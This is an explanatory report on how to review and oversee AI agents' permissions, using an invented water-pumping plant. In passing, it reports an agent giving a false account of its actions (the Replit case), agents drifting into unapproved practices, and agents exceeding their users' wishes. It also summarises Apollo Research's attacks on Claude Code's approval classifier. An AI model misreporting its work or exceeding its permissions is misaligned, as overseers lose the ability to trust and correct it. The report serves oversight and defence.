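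The AEPD calls the Rule of 2 a minimum for cybersecurity and a starting point for analysis. An agent can comply with it and still read far more personal data than its task requires. The rule also doesn't stop an authorised employee from asking the agent for records out of curiosity.

### What the pumping-plant agent should read

The table applies the tests to the plant's data. The findings are invented, like the plant.

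| Data | What the reviewer finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 main sensor channels | Daily use for detecting faults | Keep, on the copy outside the control network |
| The other 4,000 channels | One fault in 100 missed without them | Withdraw if the engineers accept a 5% loss, but keep for staff |
| Maintenance records from the last three years | Regular use, some outdated values | Keep, and mark or remove the outdated values |
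| Maintenance records from the seven years before | Rare use, possible value in an emergency | Open on request |
| Technicians' names | Needed only for assigning work | Hide from every other step |
| Network diagrams attached to old work orders | No purpose, and lasting value to an attacker | Remove from the agent's reach |
| Emails from suppliers | Untrusted input with a way to reply | Give to a separate agent without access to the records |

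The removal test covered only the sensor channels, so it does not support the decision about the older maintenance records. The plant should also test removing those records, and then test both cuts together. The agent may need an old record of a similar failure to recognise a fault from 1,000 channels. If so, it would pass the test with either cut alone but fail with both.

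## How often should the review be held?

Most rules a company could consult let it choose the review interval. The few that specify an interval cover people's accounts or conventional statistical models, not AI agents. A company therefore usually has to work out its own interval from the cost of a review, how often permissions go wrong, and how much harm a wrong permission does while it remains in place.

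### What existing rules require

The EU AI Act sets no review interval. Article 26 requires deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include certain systems used in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, to monitor them according to the provider's instructions. Article 72 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or market them as their own, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A company that keeps logs for only six months and reviews once a year will have lost half of the year's logs by the time of each review.

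Some of these duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Annex III includes critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes, so the 2027 date could matter to a plant that supplies water to the public.

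The delay covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains Article 26, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 72 is in another chapter, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus* lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products. A company that builds its own AI systems should therefore check the date for Article 72 separately.

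ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to hold internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals that they choose themselves.

Two older security standards specify intervals. PCI DSS, the standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires a review of user accounts and their privileges at least every six months. For application and system accounts, which are used by software, version 4.0.1 lets the company set the interval through its own risk analysis. The interval for an AI agent may therefore depend on whether it logs in with an employee's account or its own. NERC CIP-004, a mandatory standard for the North American power grid, requires operators to check every quarter that people with access have authorisation records, and at least every 15 calendar months that the privileges of user accounts are correct and necessary.

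US bank regulators used to recommend a yearly review of models but have withdrawn that advice. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, advised banks in *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011) to review every model at least once a year. The review would determine whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing checks on it were sufficient. The Federal Reserve issued the same text as SR 11-7.

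The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7 in April, lets the frequency of validation vary with a model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. It sets no enforceable standards. It excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other machine-learning models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice about the new guidance, cites an earlier clarification that even the old guidance did not require community banks to validate models every year.

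In November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help bank examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence". It suggests that controls could be stronger where failure or misuse would have worse consequences. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the framework describes four risk tiers but doesn't assign fixed controls to them. The framework therefore sets no binding interval for banks to review their agents.

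| Rule | Subject | Interval | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers' monitoring of high-risk AI | No number | Law, applicable from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers' monitoring of high-risk AI | No number; throughout the system's lifetime | Law; the starting date needs a separate check |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI in an organisation | Planned by the organisation | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
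| PCI DSS, user accounts | Access to payment-card systems | At least every six months | Contractual |
| PCI DSS, application and system accounts | The same | Set by the company's risk analysis | Contractual |
| NERC CIP-004 | Access to important power-grid systems | Every quarter for authorisation records; every 15 months for privileges | Mandatory |
| US bank guidance, 2011 | Banks' models | At least yearly | Guidance, withdrawn in April 2026 |
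| US bank guidance, 2026 | Banks' models, except generative and agentic AI | No number | Guidance, not enforceable |
| OCC examiner framework | Banks' use of AI, mainly generative and agentic | No binding number | Aid for examiners |

Only the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the OCC's examiner framework are specifically about AI, and none of them requires a specific review interval. The intervals in the other rules are useful reference points, but those rules were written for slower changes, such as an employee moving to another department.

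One vendor, AWS, gives more specific advice for agents. Its *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* treats reviewing an agent's permissions only once a year, or only after incidents, as a mistake. It recommends checking automated findings every week and having people conduct formal reviews at intervals that depend on the agent's risk. AWS doesn't say how to turn a risk rating into a number of months.

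### Calculating an interval

A simple model can give the interval between reviews. Suppose the pumping plant reviews its agent every T years and each review costs C, mostly in staff time. Wrong permissions arise at a rate of r a year, and each one costs the plant h a year while it remains in place.

The plant holds 1/T reviews a year, which cost C/T. A wrong permission can arise at any time between two reviews, so it stands for half the interval on average. The yearly cost of wrong permissions is therefore r × h × T/2, and the total is

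yearly cost = C/T + rhT/2

A longer interval saves money on reviews but lets wrong permissions stand for longer. The total is lowest where a small change in T makes no difference to it, so its derivative is zero:

−C/T² + rh/2 = 0

T = √(2C/(rh))

If a review costs $4,000, two wrong permissions arise each year, and each costs $50,000 a year while it stands, then T is √(8,000/100,000), or about 0.28 years (3.4 months). These figures are invented, like the plant's others. The table shows what they imply for several intervals.

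| Interval | Yearly cost of reviews | Yearly cost of wrong permissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $48,000 | $4,170 | $52,170 |
| 3 months | $16,000 | $12,500 | $28,500 |
| 3.4 months | $14,140 | $14,140 | $28,280 |
| 6 months | $8,000 | $25,000 | $33,000 |
| 12 months | $4,000 | $50,000 | $54,000 |

Small departures from the lowest-cost interval matter little. Reviewing quarterly costs less than 1% more than reviewing at that interval and is easier to schedule. Reviewing yearly costs nearly twice as much.

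The square root also limits the effect of bad estimates. If the plant overestimates h by a factor of four, it will review twice as often as it should, which raises the total cost by 25%. This helps because h is hard to estimate. One approach is to multiply the chance that somebody misuses the permission in a year by the loss that would follow. For example, a 5% chance of losing $1 million gives $50,000.

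Agents that can do little harm need far fewer reviews. If a wrong permission cost only $500 a year, the same formula would give an interval of 2.8 years. The interval should depend on how much harm an agent could do, not how advanced it is. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

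The differences matter most to a company with many agents. A hundred agents like the pumping plant's would need about 350 reviews a year, at a cost of $1.4 million. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. If staff have to rush through 350 reviews, the company may get better results by doing fewer and spending the time on the agents that could do the most damage.

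### The same half-interval in functional safety

Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective equipment, uses a very similar calculation. A shut-off valve that has stuck open looks normal until it has to close. Engineers therefore run a proof test, operating the valve to reveal faults that would otherwise stay hidden.

Let λ be the yearly rate of such hidden faults. At a time t after a successful test, the chance that the valve has already failed is about λt, as long as λt is small. This chance rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is

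average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, gives a basic formula for the share of time a single protective device will be out of action. If a valve develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 a year and the plant tests it yearly, it will be out of action about 1% of the time. Testing every six months reduces this to 0.5%.

A wrong permission, like the stuck valve, can go months without doing visible harm. The valve becomes dangerous when pressure rises, and the permission when an attacker or the agent itself uses it. The time between checks determines how long either hidden fault lasts.

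Safety engineers exclude from this λ any faults that automatic diagnostics reveal immediately. A plant can likewise exclude from r the wrong permissions that continuous monitoring reliably catches within minutes. If monitoring catches half of them, r halves and the best interval becomes about 1.4 times as long, or 4.8 months in the example.

The comparison is weaker for estimating the rate. Manufacturers can collect failure data from thousands of similar valves, while a company may have only one agent with a particular set of tools and permissions. If the plant finds two wrong permissions in its first year, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. The corresponding review intervals range from nearly ten months to less than two, so the plant should treat its first review interval as provisional.

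### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that a review finds every wrong permission. Suppose instead that each review finds a given wrong permission with probability q. The permission stands for half an interval before the first review, and then for (1 − q)/q further intervals on average. Its mean exposure time is

T/2 + T(1 − q)/q = T(1/q − 1/2)

If q is 50%, the mean exposure time is 1.5T, three times as long as with perfect reviews. The best interval falls from 3.4 months to about 2. Improving the reviews may be cheaper than holding more of them, and repeating a poor review won't help if the reviewers miss the same thing every time.

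The example also assumes that the plant corrects a wrong permission as soon as it finds it. A month's delay would add about $8,300 a year, however often the review is held. AWS warns against treating automated findings as information only, because excess access can then persist indefinitely.

The calculation also treats harm as steady. If harm grows as other software comes to rely on the agent, the best interval is shorter. But employees sometimes notice a wrong permission between reviews, which makes a longer interval acceptable.

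### A cap for catastrophic harm

Expected loss is a poor guide when a single event could ruin the company. Suppose a wrong permission has a 0.1% chance per year of leading to a $20 million disaster. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, less than the $50,000 in the earlier example, so the formula gives a longer interval, 5.4 months instead of 3.4, even though the danger is much worse.

A company that couldn't survive the loss should instead limit how long a wrong permission can stand. If the plant accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster from each wrong permission, and the risk from one is 0.1% a year, the limit is a tenth of a year, or about 36 days. This limit has to cover the worst case, in which a permission goes wrong just after one check and stands until it is corrected after the next. If a correction takes a week, the plant has to check about every four weeks.

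Every four weeks, the plant needs to check only the few permissions that could lead to a disaster. It can examine everything else quarterly. It can also set those permissions to expire unless somebody renews them, so that a missed review would interrupt the agent's work rather than leave risky permissions in force.

The 0.1% figure is uncertain because a few years of clean records can't establish such a low risk. The cap is therefore a judgement about how much uncertainty the company will tolerate. Reviews can't be held often enough to prevent damage from settings that could wreck a pump within seconds.

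### Reviews that follow a change

Wrong permissions often arise together. When a vendor releases a new model, the company may add tools, rewrite the agent's instructions and drop some approvals in the same week. If this happens the day after a quarterly review, every resulting mistake will remain in place for almost three months.

A triggered review can find these mistakes much sooner. Suppose that 1.5 of the pumping plant's 2 wrong permissions a year result from three known changes, and that a short review a week after each change finds them. At $1,000 each, the short reviews cost $3,000 a year, and the mistakes cost about $1,400 in the week before they are found. That leaves only 0.5 wrong permissions a year for the scheduled review to find, so its best interval rises to 6.8 months. The total yearly cost falls from about $28,300 to $18,600.

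Regulators and their advisers also emphasise reviewing systems when they change. The OCC's 2011 guidance advised banks to review models yearly and to validate material changes to them. According to Steptoe, under the new examiner framework, validation at a single point in time may not be enough when model updates, prompts or vendors' modifications change a system's behaviour. Steptoe also notes that giving an agent more authority or more access to customer information can materially change its risk, even if the model stays the same.

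The triggers in the table below come from this advice and from the causes of scope creep described earlier. A trigger works only if somebody learns of the change, so the table also gives a likely source of that information.

| Trigger | How the company can learn of it |
|---|---|
| A new model version or new standing instructions | Version records, and a contract that requires the vendor to give notice |
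| A new tool, data source or connected agent | Change requests, and automatic alerts when permissions change |
| Wider authority, such as a dropped approval or a higher spending limit | A log of changes to settings |
| Use for a new purpose | Requests from staff, and unusual tasks in the logs |
| A vendor's change to defaults, features or data terms | Vendor notices and release notes |
| New equipment, new operating conditions or fewer supervisors | The plant's procedure for engineering changes |
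| More errors, or more cases in which staff override the agent | Monitoring against a limit set in advance |
| An incident or near miss, at the company or with the same product elsewhere | Incident reports and security warnings |

Overrides deserve attention even when they prevent harm. According to the OCC's 2011 guidance, a high override rate is often a sign that a model needs revision. When engineers at the pumping plant reject more and more of the agent's proposed settings, they are protecting the pumps, but the rise in rejections also suggests that the agent no longer suits the plant.

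Not every change needs a full review. A vendor may issue small updates every week, and a company that held a meeting for each one would soon stop taking the meetings seriously. One person can first check whether the update changes what the agent can do, what it can read or who supervises it. If it changes none of these and the usual tests still pass, a note in the records is enough.

A triggered review that covers only the change shouldn't postpone the next scheduled review. Otherwise, a company that made a small change every two months might never hold a full review. It would then probably miss drift and growing reliance on the agent, which rarely trigger a review.

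### Whether a yearly review is enough

The pace of AI development is a rough check on the calculated interval. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, estimates the length of task that an AI model can complete in half its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Recent estimates are that this length doubles about every four months, or three times a year. At that pace, the newest models at a yearly review could handle tasks eight times as long as those at the previous review. If reviews were 3.4 months apart, the tasks would be about 1.8 times as long.

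The tasks behind these estimates are mostly in software and have results that are easy to score, unlike much of the work in a plant. The estimates also use a 50% success rate, which is far below what an unsupervised agent would need. The test set contains few very long tasks, so the figures for the strongest models are especially uncertain. The doubling time also depends on the period measured. METR's earlier estimate, based on models since 2019, was about seven months. At that rate, the tasks agents can complete would be only about 3.3 times as long after a year.

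Epoch AI, a research institute that compares models on a combined index of benchmarks, has found that no model now keeps the lead for long. A company that always switches to the leading model would therefore change models between yearly reviews, perhaps more than once. But the new leader may be only slightly better, and the company can keep its old model.

Neither measure can replace r in the formula, because a more capable model does not necessarily make any permission wrong. A yearly review may be enough for a small anomaly detector that the plant has never updated, but it is hard to defend as the only check on an agent whose vendor changes the model several times a year. A company that freezes its model avoids most of these changes, though attackers can still use newer models to look for weaknesses in its permissions.

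### Can continuous checking replace the schedule?

Some people would drop scheduled reviews altogether. They would have software work out the permissions when a task arrives, check every action against them and withdraw them when the task ends. Scheduled reviews limit how long a wrong permission lasts, but under this system it would last only until the end of the task, and there would be no standing permissions for a quarterly meeting to review.

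Setting permissions for each task has become more practical because agents receive their tasks as text. Noyan (2026) explains in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that companies settled for permissions based on job roles because changing an employee's access for every task took too much work. A program can read an agent's task and choose permissions in well under a second.

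Noyan tested a system that grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The permission must be within a fixed ceiling for the department, and it must not break rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company. It must also be one that a classifier, a small language model that reads the task, predicts the task needs. Noyan used 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company, 500 to train the classifier and 100 to test it.

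The 15 possible permissions were weighted from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent with all of them had a total weight of 31. The department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of this weight, and the classifier removed 78.3% of what remained, for a combined reduction of 84.4%. This is a large gain from a model with only 355 million parameters that took about fourteen minutes to train.

However, the 84.4% includes permissions that the agent needed. The classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the tasks, and adding the department ceilings raised this to 23%. Before the experiment, Noyan had set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a necessary permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, had to average at least 0.90. No version met both conditions.

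Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, withheld a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small classifier at the same settings. If 21% of the pumping-plant agent's 200 weekly actions lacked a permission, staff would get about 42 requests a week to add one. They might soon approve these requests without much thought, which would restore the access the classifier had removed.

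The study also provides little evidence about attacks, because all the tasks were legitimate. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much access if an attacker manipulates the description of the task. The rules against dangerous combinations are meant to help in that case. With the classifier switched off, they reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. They made no difference in the other three. Noyan suggests applying these rules while the agent works, so that they block only combinations it tries to use, but has not tested this.

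Noyan does not claim that scheduled reviews are obsolete, and the results would not support that claim even if the classifier were perfect. The correct answers in the experiment came from the fictional company's written policy, so a perfect classifier would enforce any mistakes in that policy, and monitoring would not test whether the policy itself is right.

One of Noyan's rules shows how this could happen. The ban on combining database access with outside email exempts the finance department, because the policy describes finance staff writing to auditors and vendors. If the department later handed that correspondence to an outside firm, the exemption would no longer serve a purpose, but the software would still apply it to every task without raising an alarm. Although each permission would last only minutes, the mistake would remain until somebody examined the rule.

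According to AWS, automated checks can scan every agent every day but can't supply some context, such as whether an unused permission is needed for upcoming work or whether an agent's privileges still match its role in the business. AWS sells the monitoring tools it recommends, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate their limits.

Defenders of continuous checking could reply that people should revise the rules when a problem appears, not on a fixed date. Tomašev and colleagues offer some support for this, arguing that very uncertain situations call for people to step in as needed instead of at set checkpoints. This is a good argument for triggered reviews, but such reviews depend on somebody noticing a problem. The outdated finance exemption causes no errors and blocks no work, so nobody has a reason to raise it.

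Setting permissions for each task could still allow less frequent reviews. If the cost of a wrong permission fell by 78.3%, as the weighted permissions did in Noyan's study, the pumping plant's h would fall from $50,000 to about $10,900, and the best interval would rise from 3.4 months to 7.3. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the classifier works as well under attack and counts the removal of needed permissions as a benefit. It also omits mistakes in the rules themselves, which could affect every task until the next review.

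## What does a review consist of?

A review gathers evidence about the agent, the people who work with it and the plan for doing without it, then decides how much latitude the agent should have. The eight steps below combine official advice, vendors' advice and published proposals, and no law prescribes them in this form. The order matters because the early steps determine what the later ones have to cover. For example, a reviewer can't test a new tool without knowing about it.

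| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the inventory and the owner | Register of approved agents, login records, software invoices | A list of what is actually running, with one named owner for each agent |
| 2. List changes since the last review | Version records, change requests, vendor notices, talks with staff | A dated list that marks the changes nobody has reviewed |
| 3. Compare permissions granted with permissions used | Approved list, current settings, activity logs | Permissions to keep, question or withdraw |
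| 4. Sample the action logs | Completed, refused and reversed actions | An error rate and a list of unexplained actions |
| 5. Rerun the tests | Launch tests, abnormal cases, cases from recent incidents | New results next to the old ones |
| 6. Check the people who supervise | Approval records, settings, planted errors | The share of errors that people catch |
| 7. Test the fallback | Takeover plan, staff on duty | The time staff need to take over, and any faults found |
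| 8. Record a decision and the next date | Results of the other steps | A signed record |

### Who should carry it out

The agent's owner should supply facts but not lead the review, since the owner usually benefits from the agent's work and often asked for its latitude. At the pumping plant, where the head of maintenance owns the agent, an engineer from another department could lead the review, together with a security engineer who extracts the logs and an operator who works with the agent at night. The leader needs the authority to restrict the agent, or direct access to someone who has it.

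The more harm an agent could do, the more independent the review leader should be. For an assistant that only summarises documents, a colleague from another team is enough. If an agent can write to pump controllers, the review leader and the agent's owner should report to different managers. Where a failure could injure people or cut off a town's water, the company should also bring in an outside assessor occasionally. Outsiders know the plant less well, so they are better at checking how the staff carried out the review than at repeating it.

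Practitioners have doubts about companies that check themselves. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), quotes a workshop participant who asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. Another participant noted that outside evaluations are often one-off events. The report doesn't resolve either problem.

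The evidence should be independent of the agent too. The security engineer should take logs from the systems the agent acts on, because an agent's own account can be false, as it was in the Replit case.

### Inventory, changes and permissions

A register of approved agents is rarely complete. Participants in NIST's workshops said that employees use AI services through personal accounts, and that many ordinary commercial products now include AI features. The reviewer therefore compares the register with login records, network traffic and invoices. If nobody takes responsibility for an agent, its review can stop there, and the company should suspend the agent until someone does.

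The list of changes covers the events that are meant to trigger a review, including any that failed to trigger one. It should also cover the agent's memory, which version records leave out. Zhang and colleagues predict that an agent with a lasting memory will develop operating practices that nobody approved, without raising an alarm. The pumping-plant agent might notice that the night shift accepts higher pressures and start proposing them. A reviewer could find this by reading the stored memory, or by comparing recent proposals with older ones from similar conditions.

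For the next step, the reviewer needs to know which permissions the company approved, which ones its systems now grant, and which ones the agent has used. AWS describes how to compare them in its own cloud. CloudTrail records what each agent does, and IAM Access Analyzer compares these records with the agent's permissions and lists the ones the agent has not used. AWS Config detects changes to permissions and can alert the security team almost immediately.

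AWS recommends that staff at the formal review compare the findings with the activity records for the whole period, document what they corrected, and sign off. A company can make the same comparison for any system that keeps a list of permissions and a log of their use.

Suppose the pumping-plant agent holds 24 permissions and used 17 of them in the past three months. The table divides up the permissions, again with invented numbers.

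| | Used | Not used |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 16: check whether each is wider than it needs to be | 6: ask the owner what each is for |
| Never approved | 1: find out who added it and what the agent did with it | 1: withdraw it |

The permission that the agent used without approval is the most urgent. Automated analysis of unused access would not list it, and the reviewer can find it only by comparing the settings with the approved list. Some of the six approved but unused permissions may be for emergencies or planned work.

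A permission in regular use can still be too wide. If the agent may set a pump anywhere between 60% and 100% of full speed but has only ever proposed 75% to 85%, most of the permitted range is unused. The reviewer should compare the values the agent chose with the values it was allowed to choose.

The comparison fails if several agents share one account, because the log then can't show which agent used a permission. Separate accounts solve this within one system, but an agent's work often passes through several systems. Rao and colleagues list scattered logs among the barriers to monitoring. If a pump controller doesn't log who changed a setting, the plant has to record commands before they reach the controller.

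### Action logs and tests

The pumping-plant agent takes 2,600 actions in 13 weeks, which is too many to read. The reviewers can read a random sample of 100 ordinary actions and all of the roughly 39 from abnormal conditions. They should count the two groups separately, because a combined error rate would hide the difference between them. If they found 2 errors in the random sample and 3 in the abnormal cases, the combined rate would be 3.6%, but the separate rates would be 2% and about 8%.

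Reviewers should also read every action that an engineer or a controller refused. Refused actions show what the agent would have done with more latitude. Actions that somebody later reversed show which mistakes got past the approver. Staff don't always label a reversal, so reviewers should search for settings that returned to their old value within an hour or so. Some reversals don't indicate a mistake, for example those made because demand for water changed.

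Reviewers need to know what information the agent had at the time to judge its action. Zhang and colleagues propose a decision record that preserves the agent's input, the documents it retrieved, the model version and the random seed (a number that helps engineers reproduce a run). They compare it to the fault recorders that power companies already use. Without such a record, a reviewer may see that the agent slowed a pump but not which reading led it to do so.

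Even with good records, reviewers may not yet know whether the agent was right. Rao and colleagues report that the correct answers needed to check a deployed system are often late, expensive or unavailable. When the agent predicts a bearing failure, the plant may not be able to confirm it until a mechanic opens the pump. The reviewers should mark such a case as undecided and return to it at the next review, because counting it as correct would make the agent look better than it is.

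For the test step, the company reruns the launch tests and adds abnormal cases and any incidents since the last review. It should decide beforehand how large a drop in results requires action, and run each case several times to allow for chance variation. The number of cases it needs depends on the failure rate it wants to rule out.

A review should rerun the old tests even when a change was meant only to fix a fault. Apollo Research attacked the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode and told Anthropic about some of the successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Testing only the repaired faults would not have revealed those new misses.

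### The people who supervise

Approval records are easy to misread as evidence of supervision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's requests for permission, and in August 2026 Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97%. The company says repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, concludes that human approval has become a formality, without calling the users irresponsible.

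A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A perfect approver would refuse only those 10 and approve the other 99%. An approver who approves 93% refuses 70 requests, which could include all 10 dangerous ones or none of them.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people look harder at plans. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

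The approval rate also leaves out requests that no longer reach a person. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. A reviewer should therefore look at the approval settings before the approval rate.

Other records help to interpret the rate. The reviewer can check how many requests each person gets per shift and how long they spend on each. If an engineer needs about three minutes to check a pump setting and the log shows approvals after ten seconds, somebody should ask why. The reviewer can also pick five recent approvals and ask the engineer to explain them. Supervisors need the information, time and authority to stop the agent, and a conversation often reveals which of these they lack.

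#### Planting known errors

The most direct way to find out whether approvers notice errors is to plant some. In its experiment with paid testers, Anthropic changed the text of one request per session to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request had no effect. The testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

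The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment with no project of their own at risk, so engineers may do better with their own pumps. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also making a case for replacing human approvals. The decline during a session is probably more relevant to other companies than the exact percentages, because it is a reason to test people late in a shift as well as early.

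At the pumping plant, a planted error could work like this:

1. An engineer who doesn't approve settings writes a wrong proposal that resembles a real mistake, such as one based on a stuck sensor.
2. The software puts it in the approval queue as if it came from the agent, and blocks it from the controllers whatever the approver decides.
3. The approver decides, and the software then reveals that the proposal was a test.
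4. The plant records whether the approver caught it, at what point in the shift, and after how many other requests.

The plant should tell its staff that such tests take place, and use the results to improve workloads and screens. Engineers who expect punishment for a miss may refuse good proposals just to be safe, so the reviewers should also count unnecessary refusals.

Planted errors also help estimate how many real ones got through. Suppose the plant inserts 12 errors over three months and the engineers catch 9, or 75%. In the same period, they also reject 8 real proposals that were wrong. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were about 8 / 0.75, or 11, real errors, and about 3 got through. With only 12 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 43% to 95%, which puts the number of real errors at roughly 8 to 19. The estimate also assumes that planted errors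 are as easy to notice as real ones.

If software approves the actions, the reviewer can test it in the same way. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the auto mode classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

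### The fallback and the takeover drill

The fallback has a technical part and a human part. To test the technical part, the reviewers withdraw the agent's access and check that its running tasks stop, that no queued command reaches a pump, and that the manual controls work. They also check that staff can find the readings that the agent normally collects.

The human part is harder to test. Zhang and colleagues propose an "unplug-the-agent" drill, in which the company withdraws the agent and measures whether the staff on duty can do its work in the same time. In their main example, a power grid that revises its schedule throughout the day, staff would have to do this within a 15-minute cycle. The idea comes from the accident drills that power companies already hold, but staff respond to the loss of the agent instead of an equipment failure. Zhang and colleagues would require regular drills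 for the two highest levels of their autonomy scale, which is separate from ExxonMobil's. They argue that without drills, long periods without trouble could leave staff unable to take over, and the agent's performance figures would not show it.

The proposal is untested, but the drill is also useful for agents with less autonomy. An engineer at the pumping plant approves every setting the agent proposes, but judging a setting is a different skill from working one out from the readings. Suppose the plant has 20 minutes after the agent stops before the water pressure falls too low. In a drill, the day shift finds workable settings in 14 minutes and the night shift takes 27, so the night shift fails even though the agent has worked well all year.

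The staff on duty should not know the date of the drill in advance, since a shift that has prepared will do better than usual. A second engineer should be ready to restore normal operation, and the plant should practise dangerous conditions on a simulator. It should also hold the drill on different shifts, because success by the most experienced crew is little evidence that the others would succeed.

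#### Do people lose skills after working with AI?

The best-known measurement comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps (growths in the bowel). The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after it, all done without AI.

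The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they did without AI. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

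Loss of skill is one explanation, but the study can't rule out others because it didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could also have lowered the detection rate. In the later period, examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of cases, a lower rate than unassisted doctors had achieved before, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If AI normally helps detection, this hints that something besides the doctors' skill had changed.

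*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such skill loss only in the Polish study. A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found none. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after its removal. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant.

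The Norwegian result is also inconclusive. The figures for experienced doctors are compatible with either a moderate loss or a small gain, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did no more than 25 examinations in the last phase. The two studies also used different AI products and measures. Skill loss therefore remains plausible but unproven, even in colonoscopy.

There is less evidence from industry. Zhang and colleagues treat the loss of takeover skill as a known danger but report no measurements from control rooms. Running pumps is also very different from examining a bowel, so the Polish percentages can't predict how well an operator would do. A plant that holds regular drills can time how quickly its own staff take over, and an increase in that time from one drill to the next would be better evidence for that plant than either medical study.

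### Checking the steps for gaps

NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues, lists six categories of things people monitor in an AI system after its launch. We can check the eight steps against these categories to see if anything is missing.

| NIST category | What it covers | Steps that cover it | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | 4 and 5 | Nothing |
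| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | 7, in part | Outages, delays and running costs, including staff time |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | 6, in part | People who use the output without supervising the agent |
| Security | Weakness to attack and misuse | 3 and 5, in part | Simulated attacks, such as prompt injections |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and other rules | None | Current law, contracts and the vendor's terms |
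| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | None | Effects on customers and neighbours |

The check shows that none of the eight steps covers compliance or the effects on people outside the company, so the reviewers should add both to the record. At the pumping plant, they could ask whether the agent's energy-saving settings have lowered the pressure in the highest part of town. The categories also don't cover whether the agent should have its permissions at all.

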